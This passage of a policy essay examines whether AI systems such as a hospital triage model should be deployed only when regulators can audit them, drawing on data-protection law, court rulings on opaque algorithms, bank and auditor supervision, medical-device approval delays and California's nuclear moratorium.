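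A controller must write a risk assessment before using data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Under Article 36, it must then consult the authority if the assessment shows that the project would be high-risk without safeguards. Read literally, this would send nearly every risky project to the authority, because it ignores the safeguards. Authorities read it more narrowly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains on its *Prior Consultation* page that controllers must consult it when high risks remain after they have applied safeguards. Greece's regulator, the HDPA, asks controllers to describe those remaining risks in detail, along with their possible consequences.

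So the hospital can go ahead without consulting the authority if it decides, even overconfidently, that having a nurse recheck waiting patients makes the model safe enough. If it admits that it can't tell which patients the model fails, it has to consult. Consultations are therefore uncommon, and authorities rarely hear about systems whose owners have misjudged them.

The authority has eight weeks to reply, or 14 if the case is complex. If the hospital applied on 1 March, it could expect an answer by 26 April, or by 7 June with the extension. The clock stops while the authority waits for information it has requested. If auditing a triage model takes five person-months, as assumed earlier, the authority would need two people working on it full time to finish within 14 weeks.

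The authority must give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, in particular if the controller has "insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk". A hospital that doesn't understand its model's risks therefore gives the authority a reason to object. The authority can also use its ordinary powers, including a ban on using the data. But Article 36 doesn't require the controller to wait for approval. If the deadline passes without a reply, the hospital can start, though the authority may still intervene later.

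### The older system of prior checking

Before the GDPR, a 1995 EU directive generally required organisations to notify the data protection authority when they processed personal data by computer. National law identified the kinds of processing that posed specific risks, and the authority had to examine such processing before it began. In France, organisations needed the authority's permission for some of it, including certain uses of biometric data.

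That system was closer to the audit condition because the law, not the controller, determined which projects needed a check. It also produced a great deal of paperwork. When the EU replaced the directive, it abolished the general duty to notify, saying it was costly and hadn't always improved protection. The EU's own institutions followed a separate 2001 regulation, under which their supervisor's silence after a set period counted as a favourable opinion.

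The GDPR still lets national governments require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including public health. A member state could therefore make a public hospital get permission before it uses a triage model on patients' data. Malgieri and Pasquale were right that the GDPR itself imposes no such requirement.

### A test of foreign supervisors

Article 45 of the GDPR comes closest to making permission depend on a supervisor's capacity. It lets organisations send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether the country has an independent supervisor that functions effectively and has adequate enforcement powers, so a good law with nobody to enforce it shouldn't be enough.

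If the triage vendor wants to train its model on servers in a country whose data protection regulator exists in law but doesn't function, it may lose the easiest legal way to send patient records there, even if its own security is excellent. The vendor would be restricted because of a government's failure, as it would be under the audit condition.

The consequences are milder, though, because the vendor can often use another route, such as a contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The Commission also judges a country's whole system rather than its supervisor's ability to examine a particular model, and Article 45 sets no minimum for the supervisor's staffing or technical skills.

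A country's supervision can also weaken after the Commission has approved it. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States relied partly on a board that oversees surveillance programmes. In January 2025, the board lost its quorum when President Trump removed three of its members. The transfers could continue, because a decision stands until the Commission withdraws it or a court strikes it down.

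The EU doesn't apply this test to its own members. The GDPR requires governments to give their data protection authorities enough staff, money and technical resources, but data can still move freely to a member state that fails to do so.

### The Dutch fraud system that a court could not check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI could combine 17 categories of data from bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority. It gave points for signs of possible fraud, and officials reviewed people whose total passed a cut-off. If they still thought someone was worth investigating, they filed a risk report, which could stay on a register for two years. The law didn't require anyone to tell the person about it.

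Civil rights groups sued, and the state told the District Court of The Hague (2020) that SyRI was a simple decision tree, a kind of model that is easy to audit if you can see it. But the state wouldn't disclose the model or the signs of fraud it looked for, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court said it therefore couldn't assess whether the state's description was correct.

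In February 2020, the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state had used the system only in areas it considered problem districts. The court saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background, and it couldn't tell whether the safeguards prevented this. It didn't find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The legislation failed in large part because the court couldn't check the system, which is very close to the reasoning behind the audit condition.

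The court also objected to the lack of independent review before each project. Each participating body judged whether its own data was necessary, and nobody independent assessed the combined effect on privacy. The data protection authority provided only general monitoring afterward.

The court did accept that fraud was serious enough to justify such legislation, and that risk profiles aren't unlawful in themselves. It also refused to order the state to publish the models. It left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for secrecy, so a confidential audit by an independent body might have helped save SyRI. The court didn't say how thorough such an audit would have to be.

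The government didn't appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

### Algorithms that change their own rules

France's constitutional court had considered secret algorithms two years earlier. Senators challenged a law that let public bodies make more decisions about individuals using only an algorithm, arguing that officials couldn't know which rules a self-learning algorithm had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law.

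The court found that the law already contained adequate protections. A public body has to tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, explain its main features. If it can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't base a decision on the algorithm alone. If someone appeals to the public body, it can't rely only on the algorithm again. The law also rules out fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

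The Conseil constitutionnel added that the controller must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain in detail how it treated a particular person. A public body therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation.

This is stricter than an audit condition in one respect, because a supervisor's private inspection wouldn't make up for a failure to explain. But the ruling covers only decisions that public bodies make without human involvement. It wouldn't prevent a public hospital from using an opaque triage model to advise a nurse, even though a nurse in a busy department might follow the model nearly every time.

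In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a directive under which airlines give governments their passengers' booking data. National units use computers to compare the data with police databases and with "pre-determined" criteria, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official has to review each match before the unit passes it on.

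The court gave two reasons for excluding self-learning systems. First, criteria aren't pre-determined if a system can change them, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. Second, if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the official's review and the monitoring of whether the system is lawful could become pointless. The passenger might also be unable to challenge the match effectively in court.

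These reasons lead to different results for a neural network that no longer learns. Suppose a unit trains a network on old cases, fixes its weights and has officials approve every new version. The first reason may not exclude this network, because it can no longer change its own criteria. But the second reason applies just as strongly, because an official still can't see why the network flagged a particular passenger. Lawyers disagree about how much machine learning the judgment rules out. On a cautious reading, it clearly excludes systems that revise themselves unsupervised and casts serious doubt on other opaque ones.

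The court also explained who must be able to examine the permitted systems. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to sue, but they don't necessarily get to see the criteria at that stage. A judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. Each unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisor's audits may cover them too. The units must also keep records of their processing.

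A legislature could apply this arrangement to the audit condition. The triage vendor could give patients a general explanation and give the supervisor full access, so trade secrecy would be a weak excuse for refusing an audit.

The judgment doesn't ban machine learning in other settings. It rests partly on the wording of one directive, which the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld after interpreting it narrowly. It also concerns police suspicion, where an official needs reasons relating to the individual, whereas a supervisor can count the heart attacks that a triage model missed without such reasons.

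### Voting computers that only experts could check

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. A federal technical institute had examined the machines, and the interior ministry had approved them. The ministry wouldn't publish the test reports or the documents Nedap had supplied, citing the company's secrets.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) found that using these machines was unconstitutional. They stored votes only electronically, so voters couldn't check whether the machine had recorded their choices correctly. A recount would only have processed the same electronic records. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without expert knowledge.

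Official testing couldn't make up for this, and publishing the source code would have helped little because only specialists could evaluate it. So even a supervisor with full access and excellent engineers couldn't have made the machines lawful. The audit condition is weaker because it would let the public rely on experts.

Yet the court didn't require voters to understand the software. A machine could satisfy the constitution by printing each vote on paper for the voter to check and keeping the slips for a recount. Citizens could then detect an error by counting the slips, however complicated the program was. This supports the view that a system's makers can sometimes make its results easy to verify instead of explaining how it works.

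Few AI systems allow such a simple check. Voters know whom they chose, so they can spot a mistake on a slip immediately. A patient who gets a triage score of four doesn't know the right score, so a printed copy wouldn't help. The hospital could record the score and compare it with the eventual diagnosis, but the comparison requires medical knowledge and comes after the patient has waited.

The Federal Constitutional Court based its standard on the special role of elections in a democracy, so the standard doesn't automatically apply to hospitals or banks. The court allowed exceptions, such as postal voting, where other constitutional interests justified them. It also let the 2005 result stand because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them.

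According to the *Voting machines* page of the Bundeswahlleiterin, Germany's federal election authority, voters could use the machines through the 2005 election. The court had left room for a better design, but Germany already had a workable alternative in paper ballots. The judges noted that officials could usually count these and announce a provisional result within hours.

### Stopping AI products

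Data protection authorities have stopped or delayed private AI products without first proving that anything was wrong inside the model. Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI hadn't properly informed people about its use of their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a step in which users confirmed their age.

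The Italian authority continued its investigation while people used ChatGPT. In December 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI went to court to overturn the fine. ChatGPT had been unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Keeping it blocked until the investigation ended would have added another 20 months.

The order against the Chinese company DeepSeek came closer to blocking a system because the regulator lacked access. In January 2025, the Italian authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what data they collected, where they stored it and how they used it for training. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January, two days after announcing its questions, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The companies' refusal to answer was enough for a quick decision,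 but such an order is harder to enforce when a company has no office in the country.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is Meta's lead supervisor under the GDPR because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. In June 2024, after talks with the regulator, Meta paused its plan to train AI models on public posts by adults in the EU. It began the training in late May 2025, after making its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use. The regulator asked Meta to report later on how well its safeguards were working.

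Meta's training therefore started about 11 months late, although there was no formal ban. The regulator mainly asked about users' rights and the legal basis for using their posts. An authority can answer those questions without knowing how a network produces its output, so these cases are weak evidence that data protection authorities could audit the models themselves.

### Small authorities and missing apps

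The authorities have to do this work with little money. In 2020, the browser company Brave reported that half of the EU's national data protection authorities had annual budgets of €5 million or less. If all of that went to staff at €100,000 each, €5 million would employ 50 people, who would also have to handle complaints about everything from marketing emails to security cameras. Britain's authority, then the largest in Europe, had 680 staff, but Brave counted only 3% of them, or about 20 people, as technology specialists. These figures are old, and Brave had an interest in stronger enforcement against its advertising-funded rivals. Still, the figures suggest that Europe gave authorities broad powers over technology without hiring many people who could examine it.

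The GDPR may also have discouraged new products, even though most never needed a regulator's permission. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the long-run benefit to users fell by about a third.

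Many of the apps that left may have had few users or collected data they didn't need. The missing new apps are more worrying because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so some of those they never launched would probably have been popular. However, the estimate of lost benefits depends on the researchers' model and doesn't count the value of better privacy. It's also hard to separate the GDPR's effect from other changes in the store, because it applies to every app with European users and so leaves few unaffected apps for comparison.

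The result can't be applied directly to the audit condition. The GDPR covered millions of apps, including many by hobbyists who could easily give up. A rule for high-risk AI would cover far fewer products, many of them from companies with paying customers. But each of those companies would face a heavier burden than most app developers did, because it would have to satisfy a supervisor before its first sale.

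## What financial supervision shows

Financial supervisors can stop a bank from opening because they couldn't supervise it, even if they have found nothing wrong with it. Europe adopted this rule after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991.

### Banks that nobody can see into

The Bank of England moved to close BCCI in July 1991, after the bank's auditors reported what the British government called the largest fraud in banking history. BCCI's structure had helped hide the fraud. The group had registered its holding company and one of its main banks in Luxembourg, but neither did any banking there, and the group ran most of its business from London. Luxembourg's authorities therefore didn't supervise the group as a whole, as a Federal Reserve official told Congress. A US Senate report, reproduced in FAS's *The Regulators*, concluded that BCCI's founders had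 designed the structure to avoid regulation.

Lord Justice Bingham, who investigated the affair for the British government, thought its most important lesson was to outlaw banking groups whose structure denies supervisors a clear view of the business. The government agreed and promised to let the Bank of England refuse or revoke a bank's authorisation if a complex structure or undue secrecy abroad obstructed supervision (Hansard, *HL Deb 22 October 1992 vol 539 cc859-74*, 1992).

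Bingham also blamed the supervisors. The Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long and hadn't vigorously pursued the leads it was given. A clearer structure would have helped only if somebody had acted on what it revealed.

The EU turned this lesson into law in a 1995 directive, which the glossary of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) still lists as the *Post-BCCI Directive*. The directive defines "close links" as control of a company, or ownership of at least 20% of its capital or voting rights. A supervisor may authorise a bank that has close links with another company or person only if those links don't prevent effective supervision. It must also refuse if supervision is prevented by a foreign law that governs the linked company, or by difficulty in enforcing that law. The EU's 2013 banking directive repeats the rule, and EIOPA's *Close links* page gives the same rule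 for insurers.

Suppose a company owns 30% of a new bank, and secrecy laws in the company's country forbid it to disclose its dealings with the bank. The supervisor couldn't tell whether the bank was lending recklessly to the company, so it would have to refuse the bank a licence, even without evidence that the company was dishonest.

This rule is very close to the audit condition, but it covers only obstacles that come from the bank's connections. The bank's founders bear the consequences if the owners they chose get in the way of supervision. A supervisor can't use the rule to turn a bank away over its own shortage of inspectors, so the state bears the consequences of understaffing.

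American law goes further, because a foreign bank can be refused a US branch if its home supervisor is weak. Under *12 USC 3105*, the Federal Reserve generally can't approve a branch unless the authorities in the bank's home country supervise the whole group comprehensively. Congress passed the law in 1991, partly in response to BCCI, as Gail, Norton and O'Neal explain in *The Foreign Bank Supervision Act of 1991*.

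GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, shows how the Federal Reserve used this law. By late January 1996, it had received 96 applications to open various kinds of office or buy US banks. It had approved 45 and was still considering 28. Applicants had withdrawn 17, and the Federal Reserve had sent back six, five of them because information was missing. It hadn't formally refused any, although concerns about supervision contributed to some withdrawals. Eighteen of the approvals were for representative offices, which can't take deposits and generally didn't have to meet the supervision standard.

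Approvals took 574 days on average until March 1993, when the Federal Reserve set deadlines for its staff and had its regional and central offices review applications at the same time. Later applications took 293 days on average. The real improvement is probably smaller, because GAO averaged only approved applications, and the slowest of the later ones were still pending.

The law now gives the Federal Reserve 180 days to decide on a foreign bank's application, which it can extend once by another 180. The Fed may also approve a bank whose home country doesn't yet supervise it properly, if the authorities there are "actively working" on doing so. A legislature could write a similar exception into the audit condition, so that a good triage model wouldn't automatically be kept out of hospitals because the supervisor wasn't ready to audit it.

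### The threat to delist Chinese companies

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, threatened companies already listed on US exchanges. These companies need audited accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects their auditors. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts. China had long kept the inspectors from doing this properly.

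Under the Act, the PCAOB must decide whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting the auditors in that country. Securities Law Blog's *Final Rules On The Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2022) explains that a company's shares could no longer trade on a US exchange if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. The three-year count began in 2021, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB confirms complete access to inspect and investigate Chinese auditing firms*.

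The PCAOB (2021) announced on 16 December that it couldn't fully inspect auditors based in mainland China or Hong Kong because of positions taken by the Chinese authorities. Accounting Today's *PCAOB says it can’t inspect firms in China, Hong Kong* reported that those authorities had offered access through cooperative agreements but routinely prevented it. The National Law Review reported that the SEC, the US securities regulator, eventually identified more than 170 companies whose auditors the PCAOB couldn't inspect. Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* put the number of companies facing delisting at about 200.

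The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors arrived in Hong Kong the next month. The PCAOB wanted to choose the firms and audits itself, see complete working papers and interview the auditors directly. It tested this access on two firms. On 15 December 2022, it withdrew its finding against China and Hong Kong. Later that month, Congress shortened the period of obstruction that would trigger a trading ban from three years to two.

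Vedder's *PCAOB issues new HFCA Act determination report* notes that the PCAOB's decision reflected its inspectors' access to the firms, not the quality of the audits, which had numerous deficiencies. In the final reports, published in May 2023, the inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they inspected. The companies stayed on the exchange, and the PCAOB could now deal with the bad audits through ordinary enforcement.

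The PCAOB used something like the looser reading of "able to audit". It inspected only two audit firms before withdrawing its finding, using them to judge whether China would let it inspect any firm.

PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no findings in force, but the board has to reconsider at least once a year whether to make any. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the board's chairman went to Shanghai in October 2026 to watch inspections, the first visit to China by a head of the board. Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the inspection agreement at the time. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted it wouldn't lower its standards.

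### Why the threat worked

Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created", according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Firms* (2022). Williams had an interest in presenting the agreement as a success, but the timing supports her claim. Years of negotiation had achieved little, and China opened its auditors' files within a year of the finding that began the countdown to a US trading ban.

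China could also remove the obstacle easily once it wanted to, because officials only had to change their policy and nobody had to invent anything. The companies couldn't hand over the papers without their government's permission, so the Act punished them for something they didn't control, and it worked because their government cared what happened to them.

The PCAOB could test China's promise within months because it already had inspectors, standards and long experience of inspecting auditors elsewhere. If it had needed three years to hire people, the companies might have faced delisting even after China conceded.

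The threat also led some companies to leave. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China may have found it easier to open the remaining files once companies with sensitive records were leaving.

A similar threat would probably persuade an AI vendor to show a supervisor its weights and training records. It would help much less with a network that nobody knows how to explain, because neither the vendor nor its government could solve that problem by agreeing to cooperate.

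### Banks that use their own risk models

When bank supervisors don't trust a bank's model, they can take the less drastic step of letting the bank keep lending but making it use a standard formula to calculate how much capital it needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

Under international rules, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and must hold capital of at least 8% of the total, before various additions. The standard formula assigns weights by type of loan. With its supervisor's permission, a bank can instead derive the weights for some loans from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. Banks want this permission because their own models often produce lower weights.

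Regulators have also limited how much a bank can save this way. The EU is phasing in a floor that will reach 72.5% of the standard result in 2030. The table uses invented weights for a bank whose only assets are €1 billion of loans. The standard weight is 50% and the bank's model gives 15%.

| Supervisor's decision | Risk-weighted loans | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the model, with no floor | €150 million | €12 million |
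| Accepts the model, with a 72.5% floor | €362.5 million | €29 million |
| Refuses the model | €500 million | €40 million |

With the floor in place, this bank must hold an extra €11 million of capital if the supervisor refuses to approve its model. That gives the bank a good reason to make the model easier to inspect, and borrowers don't have to wait for loans while the supervisor decides.

To get permission to use a model in the EU, a bank submits documents on its design and data, along with a review by staff who didn't build it. The bank must also show that it has used broadly similar ratings to run its own business for at least three years. Supervisors then visit the bank to trace the data, check the calculations and interview staff. They can accept the model, accept it with conditions or refuse it, and the bank needs permission again for material changes.

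Supervisors also compare the model's forecasts with what happened. If a model predicts that 1% of 10,000 borrowers will default, there should be about 100 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, there would rarely be more than 120. But a recession makes many borrowers default together, so 150 defaults in a bad year might not mean that the model is wrong. Even with thousands of loans, a supervisor needs data from several good and bad years to judge the model.

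Inspections can find many problems in models that supervisors have already approved. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks. National authorities had approved many of these models years earlier. The ECB reported that its review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%.

### Approvals before the 2008 crisis

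A fallback does not help if the supervisor wrongly believes it understands the model. In 2004, the SEC began letting large US investment banks use their own models to calculate their capital. Five banks joined the programme, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. In September 2008, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had approved four of the five, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. Bear Stearns had nearly failed that March before JPMorgan Chase bought it.

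The inspector general also found that SEC staff had seen warning signs at Bear Stearns but hadn't made the bank limit the risks. The signs included heavy borrowing, a concentration of mortgage securities and weak management of the risks those securities carried. As with BCCI, the supervisor had some of the information it needed but didn't act on it.

In June 2007, the supervisor of the British bank Northern Rock let the bank use its own models for credit risk, which reduced the capital it had to hold. The next month, the bank announced a 30% rise in its interim dividend. In September, worried depositors queued to withdraw their money. Northern Rock had run out of short-term funding. Even a perfect audit of its credit-risk model could have missed this danger, because a model of mortgage defaults doesn't measure a bank's access to funding.

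Under the audit condition, the supervisor will also usually be the one to decide whether it is able to audit a system. A supervisor that is overconfident, or under pressure not to hold up a popular product, may claim that it can. An outside body could check such claims by planting faults in a system and seeing whether the supervisor finds them.

Bank supervisors developed a related check after the crisis. The Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, gave 32 large banks the same hypothetical loans and compared the results in 2013. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, differences in modelling could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though the effect was smaller for most banks. A supervisor could similarly give every triage vendor the same patients. It would then know which models to investigate first, though not which one was right.

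### Machine learning in banks

The ECB revised its guide to internal models in July 2025 to cover machine learning. Banks may use machine learning to calculate their capital, but the models must be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. This resembles Rudin's proposal to avoid black boxes where a simpler model does as well. The burden of proof is on the bank, which can use a simpler model or the standard formula if it can't meet it.

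*Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong, is more accepting of opacity. It points out that current techniques for explaining models have serious limitations, and suggests that regulators could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. For capital calculations, regulators might restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk or apply a floor to the results.

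A hospital could use a floor too, letting an opaque triage model move patients to a more urgent category than the points table gives them, but never to a less urgent one. The table and the model together would catch at least as many heart attacks as the model alone, and a fault in the model couldn't put anyone in a less urgent category than the table does. But the urgent queue would be more crowded, because the hospital would act on false alarms from both. If the model moved too many patients up, those with real emergencies could wait longer.

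Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, relies on general supervision instead of approving each AI model. Its guideline on model risk, E-23, takes effect in May 2027 and covers AI as well as older kinds of model. Under the guideline, banks and insurers should keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, have independent staff review them, and monitor them in use, with more scrutiny for riskier models. In July 2026, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) described them as having less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The guideline is much weaker than the audit condition because a company can use a model without waiting for OSFI to examine it.

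Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board also suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop for each decision (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). A loan officer who approves hundreds of a model's recommendations a day is unlikely to notice a fault that appears only in averages across many decisions.

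### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to explain their refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

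The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that a lender must give its reasons for denying credit even if its algorithm is too complicated to understand. The Trump administration has since tried to shrink the bureau, so lenders may face less enforcement. But the duty to give reasons comes from a statute, so a change in the bureau's priorities can't repeal it.

A lender that can't work out why its model refuses applicants can't lawfully use that model to refuse them. Lenders don't have to wait for a supervisor to examine the model first, but they bear the risk if their explanations are wrong.

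A lender using a points table can easily give reasons by listing the items on which the applicant lost the most points. Reasons are harder to give when a model combines characteristics. Suppose high debt and a short credit history together raise an applicant's estimated risk of default by ten percentage points, but neither has any effect alone. If the lender measures how much the risk falls when either one is removed, each counts for ten points. If the lender measures how much the risk rises when either one is added to an applicant with neither, each counts for zero. A popular method called Shapley values averages these results and assigns five points to each. The three methods would agree on a points table, but here they give different, defensible answers, so a lender could choose whichever method gives the most convenient reasons.

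American lenders still use machine learning despite the duty, but it has affected how they use it. Some constrain their models so that, for instance, an extra missed payment can never improve an applicant's score. This makes the reasons more sensible and rules out some strange behaviour. Lenders have other motives for choosing simple models, such as lower costs and easier internal checks, so it's hard to say how much of this is due to the law.

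Blattner and colleagues' credit card experiment suggests that a lender would lose little accuracy by using a linear model with many variables. The lender could then calculate exactly how much each variable contributed to a refusal.

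## Would the rule stall deployment or change designs?

Under the rule, an AI developer could redesign an opaque model so that regulators can inspect it, much as some American lenders constrained their models. The developer could also wait until regulators can audit its existing model, leave the market, or lobby against the rule.

### A developer's four choices

Suppose the triage vendor has an opaque model that would earn €1 million a month for 36 months, until newer products replace it. (All numbers here are invented.) The supervisor needs 18 months to audit it. The vendor could spend €4 million building an inspectable version that would go on sale after six months but earn 10% less because it is less accurate. If the vendor left the market, its staff could earn €8 million on another product. Lobbying would cost €2 million and have a one-in-ten chance of winning an immediate exemption. If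 it failed, the vendor could still redesign.

| Choice | Calculation (€ million) | Expected profit (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at once, if there were no rule | 36 × 1 | 36 |
| Wait | (36 − 18) × 1 | 18 |
| Redesign | (36 − 6) × 0.9 − 4 | 23 |
| Leave | – | 8 |
| Lobby, then redesign if that fails | 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 23 − 2 | 22.3 |

Redesign wins here, but only just. More generally, let the product last *T* months and earn *R* a month. The opaque version reaches the market after *D* months and the inspectable one after *d* months. Redesign costs *K* and loses a fraction *g* of the earnings. Waiting then earns *R*(*T* − *D*), and redesign earns (1 − *g*)*R*(*T* − *d*) − *K*. Waiting is better if

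*D* < *d* + *g*(*T* − *d*) + *K*/*R*

In the example, the right side is 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 months, so the vendor should redesign if the audit takes more than 13 months and wait if it takes less. A vendor that earns €10 million a month should redesign if the audit takes more than 9.4 months. For one that earns €100,000 a month, *K*/*R* alone is 40 months, which is longer than the product will last. That vendor will wait, or leave if it can earn more elsewhere.

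Lobbying is worth its cost *L* if *q*(*RT* − *B*) > *L*, where *q* is the chance of success and *B* is what the vendor's best alternative would earn. If that alternative is redesign, *q* must be above 15%. If nobody could build an inspectable version and the supervisor could never audit the opaque one, the alternative would be to leave, and a 7% chance would be enough. Vendors therefore have the most reason to fight a rule they can't satisfy.

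The best choice for the vendor may not be the best one for patients. In the earlier example, the points table sent 95.5% of heart attacks to the urgent categories and the neural network sent 97%. Suppose nurses alone manage 92%, and the vendor's hospitals see 1,000 heart attacks a month. Over three years, a table that arrives after six months would catch 1,050 cases that the nurses would have missed, while a network that arrives after 18 months would catch 900. If the nurses already manage 94%, the table would catch 450 and the network 540, so patients would be better off waiting for the network.

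### The wait for new medical devices

A supervisor will probably take longest over the first system of each kind. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company in a new category of medical device spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in FDA approval than the companies that followed. Fierce Biotech's report on the study put the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. Smaller private companies made 14% of the follow-on devices but 7% of the truly new ones. The delay may have deterred them, although they may also have had less money for pioneering research.

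In an earlier version of the paper, Stern attributed much of the extra time to uncertainty about procedure. The novelty of the technology had little to do with it. Stern also found that later applicants got through about 40% faster once the FDA had published guidelines on what an application should contain. An AI regulator could shorten the first applicant's wait by publishing its audit methods before it takes applications. If it doesn't, each triage vendor has a reason to let a rival apply first.

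Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved established devices from its high-risk category to the less strictly regulated middle one. Afterward, patent filings and device submissions rose by 140% to 315% relative to comparable devices. These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a discussion of an earlier version, gave the increase as 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5.

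Serious injuries and other adverse events didn't rise significantly after these moves. They fell when the FDA moved devices from the middle category to the lowest, which generally requires no review before sale. Rogers attributes the fall to manufacturers in the lowest category losing a legal defence against injured patients, which gives them more reason to be careful. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which can't easily escape a lawsuit through bankruptcy. Fiedler described the safety results for the first kind of move as mixed and somewhat noisy.

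These findings are good evidence that strict review discourages new products, but they don't support abolishing review for new kinds of AI. The FDA relaxed its rules for products such as soft contact lenses, whose faults doctors already knew, and Rogers warns that relaxing them too early can raise risk. Innovation also increased more when the FDA moved devices to a lighter review than when it removed the review. A legislature might therefore avoid much of the stalling by making audits of familiar systems quicker and cheaper.

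The evidence from Europe is weaker, despite the shortage of notified bodies. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, the claim that delays under the EU's new device rules reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts until two studies appeared that year. One is an economic model and the other a survey of manufacturers, so neither directly measures how many devices Europe has lost.

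### A condition that nobody has met

Since 1976, California has banned new nuclear power plants until its energy commission finds that a way exists to permanently dispose of high-level radioactive waste. The commission has never made that finding, according to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026). The federal government is responsible for disposal. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but legal, technical and political disputes have kept it from opening.

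San Diego Gas & Electric tried several of the choices in the example. It had bought land for Sundesert, a $3 billion nuclear plant, before the law passed. San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection* describes how the project's backers then sought an exemption. The energy commission advised the legislature to refuse because of the waste problem common to all nuclear plants, not because of any flaw in Sundesert. The state senate voted 21 to 10 for the exemption in January 1978, but a committee of the other chamber rejected it, and the project ended.

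The law also discouraged the state from studying the technology. The sponsor of a 2026 bill, AB 2647, complained that state agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 plans for clean electricity because of the ban. The bill would originally have exempted reactors with a federal design licence, according to the Davis Vanguard (2026), but its supporters reduced it to a study shortly before a hearing. The governor had signed it by the end of September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026), and the ban is still in force.

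Elsewhere, such bans have ended because legislators dropped the condition. Six states have fully repealed theirs since 2016, according to Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, said the state's old law had required "a method of disposal that, quite literally, does not exist". The new law requires safe storage instead, which the industry already knows how to provide.

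It's hard to say how many reactors these bans prevented. Kaufman points out that nuclear construction stopped in every state that opened its electricity market to competition, because few companies could take on the financial risk. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016 and still has no new reactor.

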